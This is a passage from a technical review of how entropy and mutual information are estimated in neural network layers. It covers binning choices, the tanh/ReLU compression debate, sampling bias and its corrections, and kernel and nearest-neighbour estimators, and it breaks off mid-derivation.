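In a layer with 768 units, even two bins per unit give 2⁷⁶⁸ cells, so practically every input falls in its own cell. One can instead cluster the whole activation vectors and use the cluster number as the discrete variable. Voita, Sennrich and Titov did this for transformers in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019) and measured how much information the clusters at each layer contained about the tokens.

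With k clusters, the entropy can't exceed log₂ k, whatever the number of units. K-means uses straight-line distance, so rotating all the activations, or multiplying them all by the same number, doesn't change which grouping is best. Rescaling a single unit can change it, and units with large activations can dominate the distances. Because the entropy of the cluster number depends heavily on the researcher's choice of k, it is more informative to measure how much information the clusters give about a label, as Voita and colleagues did with tokens.

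### Compression in tanh and ReLU networks

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby found their two phases in estimates that used 30 equal-width bins. Information about the label rose during the first few hundred of about 10,000 epochs, and information about the input fell during most of the rest. In some runs they added a 12-unit hidden layer, which lost no information about the input or the label. They found the same two phases with a second classification rule that lacked the first rule's rotational symmetry.

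They attributed the fall to random fluctuations in training. At about epoch 350, the gradient's variation between batches became larger than its average. From then on, they argued, the weights moved randomly among settings with low training error, which increased H(X|T), the uncertainty about the input given the layer.

Saxe and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment with the original code and confirmed the rise and fall for tanh. They then replaced tanh with ReLU in the hidden layers and used their 100 bins with a range fixed over training. The estimated information about the input rose in every ReLU layer, with no compression phase. Larger networks trained on MNIST showed the same contrast, both with bins of width 0.5 and with a kernel estimate (explained in a later section).

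They also tried two other activation functions, using only the kernel estimate. Softsign, x/(1 + |x|), approaches limits on both sides like tanh but more slowly, and gave modest compression. Softplus, ln(1 + eˣ), is a smoothed ReLU and gave none.

To test whether random fluctuations in the gradients cause the compression, Saxe and colleagues trained the networks with the full data set at every step, which makes the steps deterministic. The tanh networks compressed about as much as before, so the compression doesn't require this randomness.

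### The argument from saturation

The alternative explanation that Saxe and colleagues offer is saturation, the flattening of tanh near its limits. They analyse a single unit T = tanh(wX), where X is a standard Gaussian. If bin i runs from bᵢ to bᵢ₊₁, its probability is

pᵢ = Φ(tanh⁻¹(bᵢ₊₁)/w) − Φ(tanh⁻¹(bᵢ)/w),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian is below x. With 30 equal bins from −1 to 1, the formula gives:

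| w | Inputs in the two outermost bins | H(Bin(T)) in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | almost none | 2.6 |
| 1 | 9% | 4.9 |
| 10 | 87% | 2.0 |
| 100 | 99% | 1.2 |

When w is small, all activations lie near zero and occupy few bins. As w grows, they spread over the whole range, and at w = 1 they fill the 30 bins almost evenly. When w is large, nearly every input pushes the unit close to −1 or 1, and the entropy approaches one bit. With a ReLU unit, half of the inputs produce zero and the other half produce activations that spread out in proportion to w. If the bins have a fixed width, each doubling of w therefore adds about half a bit of entropy, without limit.

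Weights typically start small and grow during training, so a tanh unit moves through the rows of the table from top to bottom. Saxe and colleagues argue that this is nearly unavoidable. Tanh is almost linear near zero, so a network with small weights can compute only an approximately linear function of its input. To learn a nonlinear rule, it needs weights large enough to push some units towards their limits.

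The fall also depends on where the bin edges are. Saxe and colleagues repeated the analysis with edges at tanh(e), with e evenly spaced from −50 to 50. Because tanh is increasing, binning tanh(wX) with these edges is the same as binning the weighted sum wX into equal widths, and the entropy keeps rising with w. When they applied the new edges to the full tanh network, compression disappeared from most layers. With bins as fine as machine precision, most layers stayed at 12 bits throughout training, and only the smallest layers near the output showed a fall, at the very end.

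One argument for equal-width bins on the activations is that the next layer computes weighted sums of T, so two activations that differ by 0.0001 will usually have almost the same effect on it, even if the sums that produced them were far apart. On this view, the crowding near −1 and 1 is a real change in what the next layer receives. But this argument doesn't justify any particular bin width, because how small a difference the next layer can use depends on its weights, which also change during training.

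Saxe and colleagues also studied linear networks, where they could avoid binning and estimation error altogether. With Gaussian inputs, every layer's activations are Gaussian too. After adding imaginary noise of variance 1 to each unit, the mutual information is exactly

I = ½ Σ log₂(1 + λᵢ),

where λᵢ is the variance of the activations along the i-th principal direction. A network with 100 inputs and 100 hidden units showed no compression as it learned. This result involves no estimator, so a more accurate one could not have changed it. The assumption about noise remains, however, and a different noise variance would give different values.

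A layer can lose information about part of its input without compressing the input overall, and a single estimate of its total information doesn't reveal this loss. In another linear network, 30 inputs affected the correct output and 70 did not. Information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose and then fell, while total information about the input showed no such fall.

### Compression without saturation

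Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby responded on the conference's public review site. They said that Saxe and colleagues had estimated mutual information incorrectly, and presented a ReLU network with both phases. Saxe and colleagues then added the kernel estimate and a nearest-neighbour estimate, and again found no compression with ReLU.

Chelombiev and colleagues applied their equal-occupancy bins to networks with the same hidden layers and task, with 50 random starts for each activation function. In individual ReLU networks, the estimated information in the hidden layers sometimes fell at first and then rose, sometimes only rose, and sometimes hardly changed. These changes mostly cancelled out in the average over the 50 starts. Tanh gave the strongest compression, but the averages also fell for ELU, Swish and a centred version of softplus, none of which has an upper limit. A kernel estimate with noise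 scaled to each layer's largest activation gave similar curves.

This quantity can therefore fall without saturation at both ends. The result is consistent with the analysis by Saxe and colleagues, because a fixed range and equal-occupancy bins measure different things. With a fixed range, growing ReLU activations add to the entropy and can mask a loss of variety in their pattern. Equal-occupancy bins remove that contribution. Some of the falls in ReLU networks may come from more inputs producing exact zeros, which would be a real loss of information. Chelombiev and colleagues acknowledge that they did not derive their estimators rigorously and tested only very small networks.

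They also found that ReLU networks compressed strongly when trained with L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Smaller weights shrink the activations, which would by itself lower an entropy estimated with fixed-width bins. But they used equal-occupancy bins, and uniform shrinkage does not change that estimate, so the pattern of activations must have changed as well.

In *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models*, Nash, Kushman and Williams (2019) estimated a lower bound on I(X;T) without using bins. They trained a second network to assign probabilities to images given the activations of a ReLU network that recognised MNIST digits. The better the second network predicts the image, the higher the bound. At checkpoints between 0 and 100,000 training steps, the bound for every layer rose and then fell. The experiment doesn't show whether the bound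 fell because information disappeared or because it became harder for the second network to extract. It does show that the rise and fall in ReLU networks also appears without binning.

### Changing only the number of bins

Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, tested the effect of binning by analysing the same trained networks with 30, 100 and 256 equal-width bins. Drawing on a 2020 review by Bernhard Geiger, they also listed six earlier studies that had observed compression, six that had not, and nine with mixed results.

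For tanh, 30 bins reproduced the two phases in every layer. More bins raised all the estimates. Some layers' curves stayed apart and still showed the phases, while the other curves moved together near the maximum. For ReLU, 100 bins reproduced the absence of compression, but with 30 bins, some deeper layers appeared to have more information about the label than the layers before them.

Lorenzen and colleagues describe this last result as a breakdown of the estimate because it violates the data processing inequality. But the inequality doesn't apply to values binned only for the measurement. The violation shows that using 30 bins merged activations that the next layer could still distinguish, and that the differences between them carried information about the label. Lorenzen and colleagues conclude that the choice of binning could lead a researcher to either support or reject the claims about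 compression.

### Quantised networks

Lorenzen and colleagues avoided this choice by training networks that compute with few-bit numbers. In their 8-bit networks, each unit can take 256 evenly spaced values between the layer's smallest and largest activation in the current epoch. The network rounds every activation to one of these values before passing it on, both during and after training, though the gradient calculations use unrounded numbers. These values serve as the bins, and running all 4,096 patterns gives the exact value of I(X;T). Rounding the activations of a trained network would only have been another form of binning.

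They trained 50 networks of each type for 8,000 epochs. The 8-bit networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones. The results varied with the activation function and the number of bits:

| Bits per activation | Activation function | Information about the input during training |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | tanh | Rises and falls in the output layer and last hidden layer; nearly constant and high in the other hidden layers |
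| 8 | ReLU | Rises and falls in the output layer; rises in the hidden layers, with little or no fall |
| 4 | Both | More loss between layers, with curves similar to those from coarse bins; the networks fit the data less well |
| 32 | Both | Almost no loss between layers |

The 8-bit tanh results support only part of the original finding. The last hidden layer does compress, and this can't be an artefact of the measurement. The earlier hidden layers also compress when the analysis uses 30 bins, but at 8 bits they keep almost all the patterns distinct. For those layers, the fall in the original plots comes from using bins much coarser than the numbers these networks compute with.

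Results from the 4-bit networks suggest that the finer differences are useful. Each unit in these networks has 16 levels, so a layer of 3 units has exactly 4,096 possible states and can keep all 4,096 patterns apart only by giving each its own state. These networks lost more information and learned the task less well. Lorenzen and colleagues infer that coarse binning of an ordinary network leaves out information that the network needs.

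ReLU networks sometimes show compression. Lorenzen and colleagues trained an 8-bit ReLU network with hidden layers of 16, 8, 4 and 2 units on MNIST. The information in its later layers rose and then fell slightly at around epoch 1,500. The 2-unit layer limited its accuracy to about 90%. Networks without such a narrow layer exceeded 95% accuracy, but the information stayed at its maximum in all their layers except the last.

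These values are exact for the quantised networks, but Lorenzen and colleagues concede that they have in a sense only moved the discretisation elsewhere, since choosing 8 bits replaces choosing 256 bins. The advantage is that the network computes with the same levels the researcher measures, so any information lost in the measurement is also unavailable to the later layers. Lorenzen and colleagues had hoped to settle the dispute about compression, but concluded that whether it occurs depends on the network.

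### What to report about the bins

To interpret or reproduce a binned entropy, a reader needs to know:

- the bin edges, or the width and range, in the same units as the activations (a number of bins alone isn't enough for units without limits);
- whether all units, layers and epochs share the same edges, and otherwise the rule for setting them;
- any normalisation, rescaling or rotation of the activations before binning;
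- the treatment of repeated values and values on an edge, such as the zeros of ReLU units;
- the precision of the recorded activations;
- the number of inputs and the number of cells they occupy;
- for clusters, their number, the distance measure and how the algorithm chose its starting centres.

The estimate should also appear at several bin widths, such as half and double the main one. If halving the width adds a similar number of bits at every epoch, the choice of width shifts the curve without changing its shape. If the estimate levels off at log N as the bins shrink, nearly every input has its own cell. When the trend over training changes direction with the width, any claim of compression holds only for the widths at which the estimate falls.

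## Too few samples: bias and the ceiling at log N

With the bins fixed, a layer's binned entropy depends only on the probability of each cell. Researchers rarely know these probabilities, so they run N inputs through the network, count how many activations fall in each cell, and put the observed frequencies into the formula for H. This plug-in estimate is too low on average. When the cells far outnumber the inputs, the estimate can depend almost entirely on N.

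### Why the plug-in estimate is too low

A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy. Suppose someone estimates this from two flips. Half the time, the flips match, the observed frequencies are 1 and 0, and the estimate is 0 bits. Otherwise, the frequencies are 1/2 and 1/2, and the estimate is 1 bit. The average estimate is 0.5 bits, half the true value.

The same happens with any number of cells, because −p log p is concave (its graph bends downwards). By Jensen's inequality, the average of a concave function over fluctuating values is at most the function's value at their average. The observed frequencies fluctuate around the true probabilities, so the plug-in estimate is less than H on average, unless a single cell has all the probability, in which case it equals H.

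Paninski (2003), in *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information*, derives the size of the error from an identity. Write p for the true probabilities, p̂ for the observed frequencies and Ĥ for the plug-in estimate. Then

Ĥ − H = Σ (pᵢ − p̂ᵢ) log pᵢ − D(p̂‖p),

where D(p̂‖p) = Σ p̂ᵢ log(p̂ᵢ/pᵢ) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch between two distributions that is never negative. The first sum averages to zero, so the bias is minus the average divergence. When every cell receives many samples, the divergence is close to ½ Σ (p̂ᵢ − pᵢ)²/pᵢ. The average of (p̂ᵢ − pᵢ)² is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/N, so each cell contributes (1 − pᵢ)/2N. Adding this up over the m cells that have nonzero probability gives

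bias ≈ −(m − 1)/2N nats.

Paninski also proved that the bias is never larger in size than ln(1 + (m − 1)/N) nats, for any distribution.

The estimate also cannot exceed log N, however large the true entropy is. N samples occupy at most N cells, and the estimate is highest when each sample falls in a different cell, so that every frequency is 1/N.

For example, a layer of seven binary neurons, each independently 0 or 1 with probability 1/2, has 128 cells and 7 bits of entropy. With 1,000 samples, the bias is about 127/2,000 = 0.064 nats, or 0.09 bits. Ten such neurons have 1,024 cells, and the same formula gives a bias of 0.74 bits. That approximation is less accurate when there are about as many cells as samples, and Paninski's formula for equally likely cells gives about 0.85 bits. Twenty neurons have 1,048,576 cells and 20 bits of entropy, but the estimate cannot exceed log₂ 1,000 = 9.97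 bits, and it would be almost the same for 30 neurons or 300.

Binned activations reach this point much sooner. A layer of 10 tanh units with 30 bins each has 30¹⁰ cells, about 5.9 × 10¹⁴, so its entropy could be as high as 49 bits, but the ceiling for 10,000 images is 13.3 bits. The activations may well occupy only a small fraction of the cells, but a researcher usually doesn't know this in advance.

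Error bars don't show this bias. The variance of the plug-in estimate is at most (ln N)²/N in squared nats, however many cells there are. For the layer of 20 fair neurons, nearly every set of 1,000 samples gives between 9.95 and 9.97 bits, so repeated experiments agree closely on a value that is about 10 bits too low. Paninski warns that standard confidence intervals usually miss the true entropy when both N and the number of cells are large, and he asks authors to report both numbers.

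### How many neurons a sample can support

*Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (Nothnagel and Geiger, 2026) studies this problem in networks whose hidden neurons output only 0 or 1. The entropy of such a layer is finite and can be estimated without bins, so any error comes from sampling alone.

They first simulated data whose true entropy was known. They drew 1,000 vectors of D independent bits, for every D from 1 to 20, with each bit equal to 1 with probability 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, and averaged the results over 20 repetitions. The plug-in estimate followed the true value up to about 7 or 8 bits per vector. Above that, it was too low for all three probabilities, and as D grew it began to level off towards log₂ 1,000.

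An estimate can be well below the ceiling and still be badly wrong. If each of D = 20 independent bits equals 1 with probability 0.9, the true entropy is 9.4 bits, below the ceiling of 9.97. But the plug-in estimate from 1,000 samples averages only about 7.7 bits. A few vectors, such as the one with all bits equal to 1, occur many times and lower the estimate, while most of the many rare vectors never appear in the sample.

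For a general rule, Nothnagel and Geiger turned to Wu and Yang (2014), in *Minimax rates of entropy estimation on large alphabets via best polynomial approximation*. Wu and Yang compared the plug-in estimate with the best possible estimator, judging each by its mean squared error on the distribution that suits it least. For k cells, and leaving out constant factors, they found these errors:

| Estimator | Squared bias | Variance |
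|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | (k/N)² | (log k)²/N |
| Best possible | (k/(N log k))² | (log k)²/N |

The two estimators differ only in their bias. Once N reaches the order of k²/(log k)², the plug-in estimate's squared bias is no larger than its variance, and no estimator can improve on the plug-in estimate by more than a constant factor.

From this condition, Nothnagel and Geiger concluded that 800 samples are enough for a layer of about 7 binary neurons, and 10,000 samples for about 10. The rule is only approximate because it omits the constants, and it does not guarantee any particular accuracy. It also depends on the base of the logarithm. For 10 neurons, k²/(log k)² is about 10,500 with logarithms to base 2 and 21,800 with natural logarithms, which Wu and Yang use. However, the first-order formula supports the suggested widths. For fair neurons, it gives a bias of 0.11 bits for 7 neurons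 with 800 samples and 0.07 bits for 10 neurons with 10,000 samples, which is small enough for most comparisons between layers.

Each extra binary neuron doubles k and so nearly quadruples the required N. Nothnagel and Geiger point to a binary network that Raj and colleagues analysed in 2020. Its 20-neuron layers have about a million possible states, too many for the 60,000 samples that Nothnagel and Geiger assume were available. They raise the same objection to the 8-bit networks of Lorenzen and colleagues. A layer of 8 neurons with 8 bits each has 2⁶⁴ states, or about 10¹⁹, so by this rule it would need about 10³⁵ samples.

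### The data set as a sample or as the whole distribution

Lorenzen and colleagues answer this objection by defining the input distribution as the data set itself, with every example equally likely. Running every example through the network then gives the exact frequency of each state, and the plug-in formula gives the exact entropy, so nothing is being estimated. The number of possible states doesn't matter, because 4,096 examples can't occupy more than 4,096 of them.

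This reply works for the task with 4,096 patterns, where the data set is the whole distribution. There are too few samples only if the researcher leaves patterns out. Nothnagel and Geiger did this in their experiments on the task. Following earlier work, they used only a validation set of about 800 patterns, which they acknowledge was too few for their layers of 8 and 10 neurons.

The reply is weaker for photographs or handwritten digits, because researchers usually want conclusions about images beyond the data set. Lorenzen and colleagues acknowledge that such data are a sample from a larger distribution and that they don't discuss the resulting uncertainty. Their values for MNIST are exact for the images they used but may be far too low for handwritten digits in general.

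If a researcher treats the data set as the whole distribution, the entropy describes how the layer groups those inputs. A fall from 13.3 to 10 bits on 10,000 images means that the layer now sends many of these images to shared cells. Comparisons between layers or epochs are valid as long as the images and the bins stay the same. Comparisons between data sets of different sizes are not valid, because a layer that separates every image has an entropy of 9.97 bits on 1,000 images and 13.3 bits on 10,000. A layer whose entropy stays at log N throughout training may still be changing in ways that these inputs are too few to show.

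If the data set is a sample, the claim can extend to new inputs, but the researcher has to show that the bias is small. An estimate at log N supports only the conclusion that the layer has many more states than the researcher can count from the sample. When the estimate falls below log N, more inputs are sharing cells, but the size of the fall in the true entropy is unknown because its starting value is unknown.

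Training may reduce the number of cells that matter. Hintze and Adami used 20 two-state hidden neurons and 60,000 training images. If every joint state could occur, the first-order formula would give a bias of more than 12 bits. They measured an entropy of only 3.319 bits, far below the ceiling of 15.9 bits. That is the entropy of about 10 equally likely states, one for each digit, and with so few states the bias would be negligible.

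The argument is partly circular, since the small number of states comes from the estimate whose accuracy is in question. Nothnagel and Geiger similarly note that a low true entropy would reduce the number of samples needed for 8-bit networks, but nobody knows the true entropy beforehand. Hintze and Adami have separate evidence for a small number of states, because they clustered the original continuous activations and found that about ten clusters described them best.

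Another way to avoid this circularity is to count the samples that are alone in their cells. I. J. Good and Alan Turing showed that the fraction of such samples estimates the probability that the next input will fall in an unseen cell. If that fraction is 1% and there are 2²⁰ possible cells, the unseen cells can add at most about 0.3 bits to the entropy. If most samples are alone in their cells, the bias cannot be low.

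### Corrections for the bias

The Miller-Madow correction adds the first-order bias back to the estimate:

Ĥ + (m̂ − 1)/2N nats,

where m̂ is the number of cells that contain at least one sample. Researchers use the occupied cells because they rarely know how many cells have nonzero probability. This makes the correction too small when many cells are still empty.

The jackknife gives a similar result without counting cells. The researcher leaves out one sample at a time, recomputes the estimate, and averages the N results. The jackknife estimate is N times the original estimate minus (N − 1) times this average. A bias of the form c/N contributes c to each term, so it cancels.

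Both corrections work well when the bias is already small. For fair binary neurons and 1,000 samples, the average estimates in bits are:

| Neurons | True entropy | Plug-in | Miller-Madow | Jackknife |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 6.9 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 9.6 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 20 | 10.0 | 10.7 | 11.4 |

The last row shows the most these corrections can add. Paninski proved that when the cells are equally likely and samples are very few, Miller-Madow adds only half a nat (0.72 bits) and the jackknife one nat (1.44 bits), a small part of a 10-bit error.

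Extrapolation in N also uses the next term of the expansion. For a fixed distribution, the bias is a series in 1/N, 1/N² and so on, so a researcher can compute the estimate on the full sample and on random halves and quarters of it, plot the results against 1/N, and extend a fitted line or curve to 1/N = 0. With 7 fair neurons, 500 samples give 6.81 bits on average and 1,000 give 6.91, so a straight line reaches 7.01. With 20 neurons, the same sample sizes give about 9 and 10 bits, and the line reaches only 11. An estimate that gains a full bit whenever the sample doubles is growing like log N, and extrapolating it is pointless. Subsampling is therefore a useful check even for someone who doesn't plan to correct the estimate.

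Paninski's "best upper bounds" estimator takes a different approach. The plug-in, Miller-Madow and jackknife estimates can all be written as

Ĥ = Σ aⱼ hⱼ,

where hⱼ is the number of cells with exactly j samples and aⱼ is a fixed coefficient. For the plug-in estimate, aⱼ = −(j/N) log(j/N). Each choice of coefficients corresponds to a polynomial in p, and the bias depends on how closely this polynomial follows −p log p. Choosing the closest polynomial would make the bias small, but its coefficients are large and alternate in sign, so the estimate would vary wildly from sample to sample. Paninski instead chose the coefficients to keep an upper bound on the total error low for every distribution over a known number of cells.

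In a test with 50 samples and 200 cells, he computed the errors exactly for a family of distributions, ranging from one where a single cell is certain to one where all cells are equally likely. The new estimator's largest error was about half the jackknife's and a fifth of the plug-in estimate's. It did somewhat worse than the plug-in estimate when the true entropy was close to zero. Nothnagel and Geiger expect it would make slightly wider binary layers measurable, but not the layers of contemporary networks with the usual data sets.

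### Priors on the entropy

Bayesian estimators start from a prior, a distribution over the possible sets of cell probabilities, and update it with the observed counts. Many use a Dirichlet prior, whose parameter β acts like β extra samples in every cell. Setting β = 1 makes every set of probabilities equally likely before any data are observed.

Nemenman, Shafee and Bialek showed in *Entropy and Inference, Revisited* that a Dirichlet prior with a fixed parameter β confines the entropy to a narrow range before any data arrive. With 1,000 cells and β = 1, the prior puts the entropy at about 9.36 bits, with a standard deviation of only 0.02. Other fixed values of β favour other entropies, also within a narrow range. Until the sample is large, the estimate mostly reflects the prior, and its small error bar makes it look reliable.

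To remedy this, they averaged over all values of β, with weights that make the prior nearly flat over the range of possible entropies. The data then determine which values of β count most. In tests with 1,000 cells, the error fell to about 10% of the true entropy with as few as 30 samples. The errors of the plug-in and Miller-Madow estimates were too large to fit on the same graph until there were more than 100 samples.

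The information in a sample this small comes from coincidences, which are pairs of samples that fall in the same cell. Thirty samples from 1,000 equally likely cells produce less than half a coincident pair on average, while 30 samples from 50 such cells produce about nine. The estimator can therefore estimate roughly how many cells matter without identifying them. Nemenman and colleagues name two ways it can fail. The data may not favour any particular β, which leaves a wide range of possible entropies, or they may favour values near zero, where the prior is no longer close to flat.

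*Entropy and information in neural spike trains* (Nemenman, Bialek and de Ruyter van Steveninck) later reported good results on recordings of nerve cells with very few samples. In *Neural coding of a natural stimulus ensemble*, systematic errors remained with a flat prior on the entropy but were closer in size to the error bars. *Bayesian Entropy Estimation for Countable Discrete Distributions* (Archer, Park and Pillow, 2013) extended the approach to cases where the number of possible outcomes is unknown or infinite.

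### When no correction helps

Paninski proved in *Estimating Entropy on m Bins Given Fewer Than m Samples* that entropy can be estimated with fewer samples than cells. But Wu and Yang show that if N is below the order of k/log k, every estimator has a substantial error for some distribution over the k cells, and the error doesn't vanish as N and k grow together. For 20 binary neurons, k/ln k is about 76,000, so even the full MNIST collection of 70,000 images is near the limit. For 10 units with 30 bins each, k/ln k is about 1.7 × 10¹³.

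Wu and Yang's limit is for the worst case, and entropy can be much easier to estimate for a layer whose activations concentrate in a few cells. But if no two samples fall in the same cell, the counts are just N ones, and an estimator that uses only the counts must return the same value whether the true entropy is 30 bits or 300. When cells are equally likely, such coincidences become common only when N is near the square root of the number of cells, which is about 24 million inputs for 5.9 × 10¹⁴ cells.

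The researcher can then collect more inputs, use wider bins, measure fewer units at a time, or treat the data set as the whole distribution and limit the claims to that data set. Using wider bins or fewer units changes the quantity being measured.

### Why information about the label comes out too high

The binned layer's information about a label C is H(Bin(T)) minus H(Bin(T)|C). Estimates of both terms are biased downwards, but the second is usually biased more because it requires a separate entropy estimate for each label, using only the samples with that label. The estimated information is therefore usually too high.

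To first order, if label c can occupy m_c cells and all labels together can occupy m, the bias of the difference is

[Σ (m_c − 1) − (m − 1)]/2N nats.

If each of the L labels can occupy all m cells, this bias equals (L − 1)(m − 1)/2N. If no two labels share a cell, the m_c add up to m and the bias is −(L − 1)/2N, which is slightly negative. Paninski stresses this exception because others had claimed that the bias is always positive.

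At the ceiling, the error in the estimated information about the label can be as large as the label's entropy. Suppose 1,000 images, 100 for each digit, all fall in different cells. The overall entropy estimate is log₂ 1,000 = 9.97 bits, and the estimate within each digit is log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits. The difference, 3.32 bits, is the estimated information about the digit, and it equals the entropy of ten equally common digits. The layer would therefore appear to identify every digit perfectly even if its activations were random noise.

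Researchers can measure the bias by shuffling the labels. They keep the activations fixed, assign the labels to them in random order, and repeat the calculation, ideally many times. Shuffled labels have no connection with the activations, so the true mutual information is zero and the average estimate is the bias. In the example above, shuffling leaves the estimate at 3.32 bits, so the original estimate is no evidence that the layer distinguishes digits.

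The control is worth running even when the entropy estimate is accurate, because a layer narrow enough for N samples may be much too wide for the N/10 samples available for each of ten labels. With seven fair binary neurons and 1,000 samples, the bias in H(T) is only 0.09 bits. But if the samples are divided among ten labels unrelated to the neurons, each label has 100 samples for 128 cells, and the estimated mutual information averages about 0.9 bits, although the true value is zero.

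Subtracting the shuffled average from the original estimate is common but only approximate. Shuffling spreads each label over all the occupied cells, while each real label may occupy only a few. The bias is then larger in the shuffled data than in the real data, so the subtraction removes too much. If every image has its own cell, the corrected estimate is zero even for a layer that identifies every digit.

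Too few samples therefore tend to move points left and up in plots of I(T;Y) against I(X;T) like those of Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby. The size of the shift changes during training as the activations spread out or draw together, so it can also alter the shape of a curve.

### The limit on guaranteed lower bounds

A researcher who can't estimate a large mutual information accurately might hope to prove at least that it exceeds some value. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, showed that the sample size limits this too. Consider any procedure that takes N samples and returns a number that is, with probability at least 0.99, no greater than the true mutual information. The guarantee must hold for every possible distribution. Then for N of at least 50, the procedure returns at most

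2 ln N + 5 nats

with probability at least 0.96, however large the true value is. For 1,000 samples this is 27 bits, and for 10,000 it is 34.

The proof again depends on coincidences. We start with a distribution that has very large entropy, keep its cN² most likely cells, where c is a constant, and replace all the rarer cells with cN² new cells that share the remaining probability evenly. The new distribution has 2cN² cells, so its entropy is at most 2 ln N plus a constant. In both distributions, N samples are unlikely to include two from the same rare cell, and without such a repeat the counts look alike. A procedure that is safe for the new distribution must therefore also return a low number for the original.

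The theorem covers methods that train a neural network to raise a lower bound on mutual information. Belghazi and colleagues introduced one such method, MINE, in 2018 and claimed that the number of samples it needs grows only polynomially. McAllester and Stratos found an error in the proof. With the error corrected, the required number grows exponentially with the range of values the trained network can output.

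The theorem limits what researchers can claim about compression in hidden layers without further assumptions. To show that the information fell from 40 bits to 30, they need a lower bound above 30 bits on the initial information, and 1,000 samples can't reliably provide one.

The limit does not apply to upper bounds, or to estimators without a guarantee. McAllester and Stratos propose one such estimator. It trains one model to predict a variable without seeing the other variable, and a second model to predict it from the other variable. Each model's average prediction loss, measured on the whole distribution, is an upper bound on an entropy. The difference between the losses estimates the mutual information but does not bound it from either side. In their tests on synthetic data, this estimator outperformed the existing methods based on lower bounds. Guarantees are also still possible under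 assumptions about the distribution, for example that only a small number of cells can occur.

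## Estimating without bins: kernels, nearest neighbours and added noise

Binning treats two activations as identical if they fall in the same bin and as completely different if they don't. Kernel and nearest-neighbour estimators use the distances between activations instead, so they need no bin edges. Both still need a length scale, which the researcher chooses for a kernel estimate and which comes from the spacing of the data for a nearest-neighbour estimate.

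### Kernel estimates

A kernel estimate places a Gaussian of scale σ on each of the N recorded activations and averages the results:

p(t) = (1/N) Σ φ(t − tₖ),

where φ is the density of Gaussian noise Z with standard deviation σ in every unit. If the N inputs are the whole input distribution, p is exactly the distribution of T + Z, the activation with noise added during the measurement. The mutual information I(X;T + Z) is then the entropy of this mixture minus h(Z).

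The entropy of a Gaussian mixture has no closed formula, but Kolchinsky and Tracey (2017), in *Estimating Mixture Entropy with Pairwise Distances*, derived bounds that need only the distances between the centres. For the upper bound, we write the entropy as the average of −ln p(t). When t comes from the Gaussian around tⱼ, p(t) is a sum of N exponentials. The logarithm of such a sum is a convex function of the exponents, so by Jensen's inequality its average is at least its value at the average exponents. These averages depend only on the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the Gaussians around tⱼ and tₖ, which is ‖tⱼ − tₖ‖²/2σ². Subtracting h(Z) leaves

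I(X;T + Z) ≤ −(1/N) Σⱼ ln[(1/N) Σₖ exp(−‖tⱼ − tₖ‖²/2σ²)] nats.

The lower bound is the same expression with 8σ² in place of 2σ². For two equally likely activations, the bounds and the true value are:

| Distance between the activations | Lower bound, bits | True value, bits | Upper bound, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 2σ | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| 4σ | 0.82 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 8σ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

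When the activations form tight groups that are far apart compared with σ, both bounds equal the entropy of the group sizes. At intermediate distances they can differ by more than a factor of two, so a researcher should plot both. If one curve falls during training while the other stays flat, the true value may have fallen or stayed flat.

As σ shrinks, every exponential goes to zero except the one that compares an activation with itself, which is always 1. Each inner average therefore approaches 1/N, and both bounds approach log N. As σ grows, every exponential approaches 1 and both bounds approach zero. The scale σ thus acts like the bin width, and a published kernel estimate means little without it. Doubling all the activations has the same effect as halving σ.

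Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, applied these bounds to image classifiers. They compared ordinary networks with networks trained on images altered to cause errors, and estimated that the second kind held less information about the input. In their formula, N is the number of images in a mini-batch, so the estimate for a batch of 128 images can be at most 7 bits. A network can also have a lower estimate at the same σ just because its activations are smaller. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the estimators describe how tightly the activations cluster.

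They estimate the information about the label by subtracting the average within-class estimate from the overall estimate, using the same formula for both terms. They present the results as upper and lower bounds, but the difference between two upper bounds is not a bound in either direction. A valid upper bound requires the upper formula for the overall term and the lower formula within the classes.

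If the N inputs are a sample from a larger distribution, the mixture entropy is too low on average, for the same reason as the plug-in estimate with bins. Leaving out each activation's comparison with itself removes the ceiling at log N, but can make the estimate too high, because new activations often fall where there are no kernels. This error grows with the number of units. Nash and colleagues consider kernel estimates unsuitable for large networks, and cite a 2016 test by Theis and colleagues on image patches of only 6 × 6 pixels. In that test, kernel methods greatly underestimated the likelihood of the data even with very many samples, which corresponds to overestimating the entropy.

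### Distances to the nearest neighbours

A short distance from an activation to its k-th nearest neighbour indicates a high density around that activation. Kozachenko and Leonenko used this in 1987 to estimate differential entropy. *Estimating Mutual Information* (Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, 2004) derives their estimator using only one approximation.

Let εᵢ be the distance from activation tᵢ to its k-th nearest neighbour, and let Pᵢ be the probability that a new activation falls within that distance of tᵢ. For each of the other N − 1 activations, imagine a ball around tᵢ that just reaches it. The probability inside such a ball is itself a random number, uniform between 0 and 1, because the ball's radius is a random draw from the distribution of distances. Pᵢ is the k-th smallest of N − 1 such numbers, whatever the density looks like. The average of its logarithm is

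E[ln Pᵢ] = ψ(k) − ψ(N),

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large arguments. For whole numbers the difference is easy to compute:

ψ(N) − ψ(k) = 1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/(N − 1).

The approximation is that the density is constant inside the ball. With V_d for the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions (2 on a line, π in a plane), this gives Pᵢ ≈ p(tᵢ) V_d εᵢᵈ. Taking logarithms and averaging −ln p(tᵢ) over all N activations gives the estimate:

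ĥ(T) = ψ(N) − ψ(k) + ln V_d + (d/N) Σ ln εᵢ nats.

(Kraskov and colleagues define ε as twice the distance, which changes the volume constant but not the result.)

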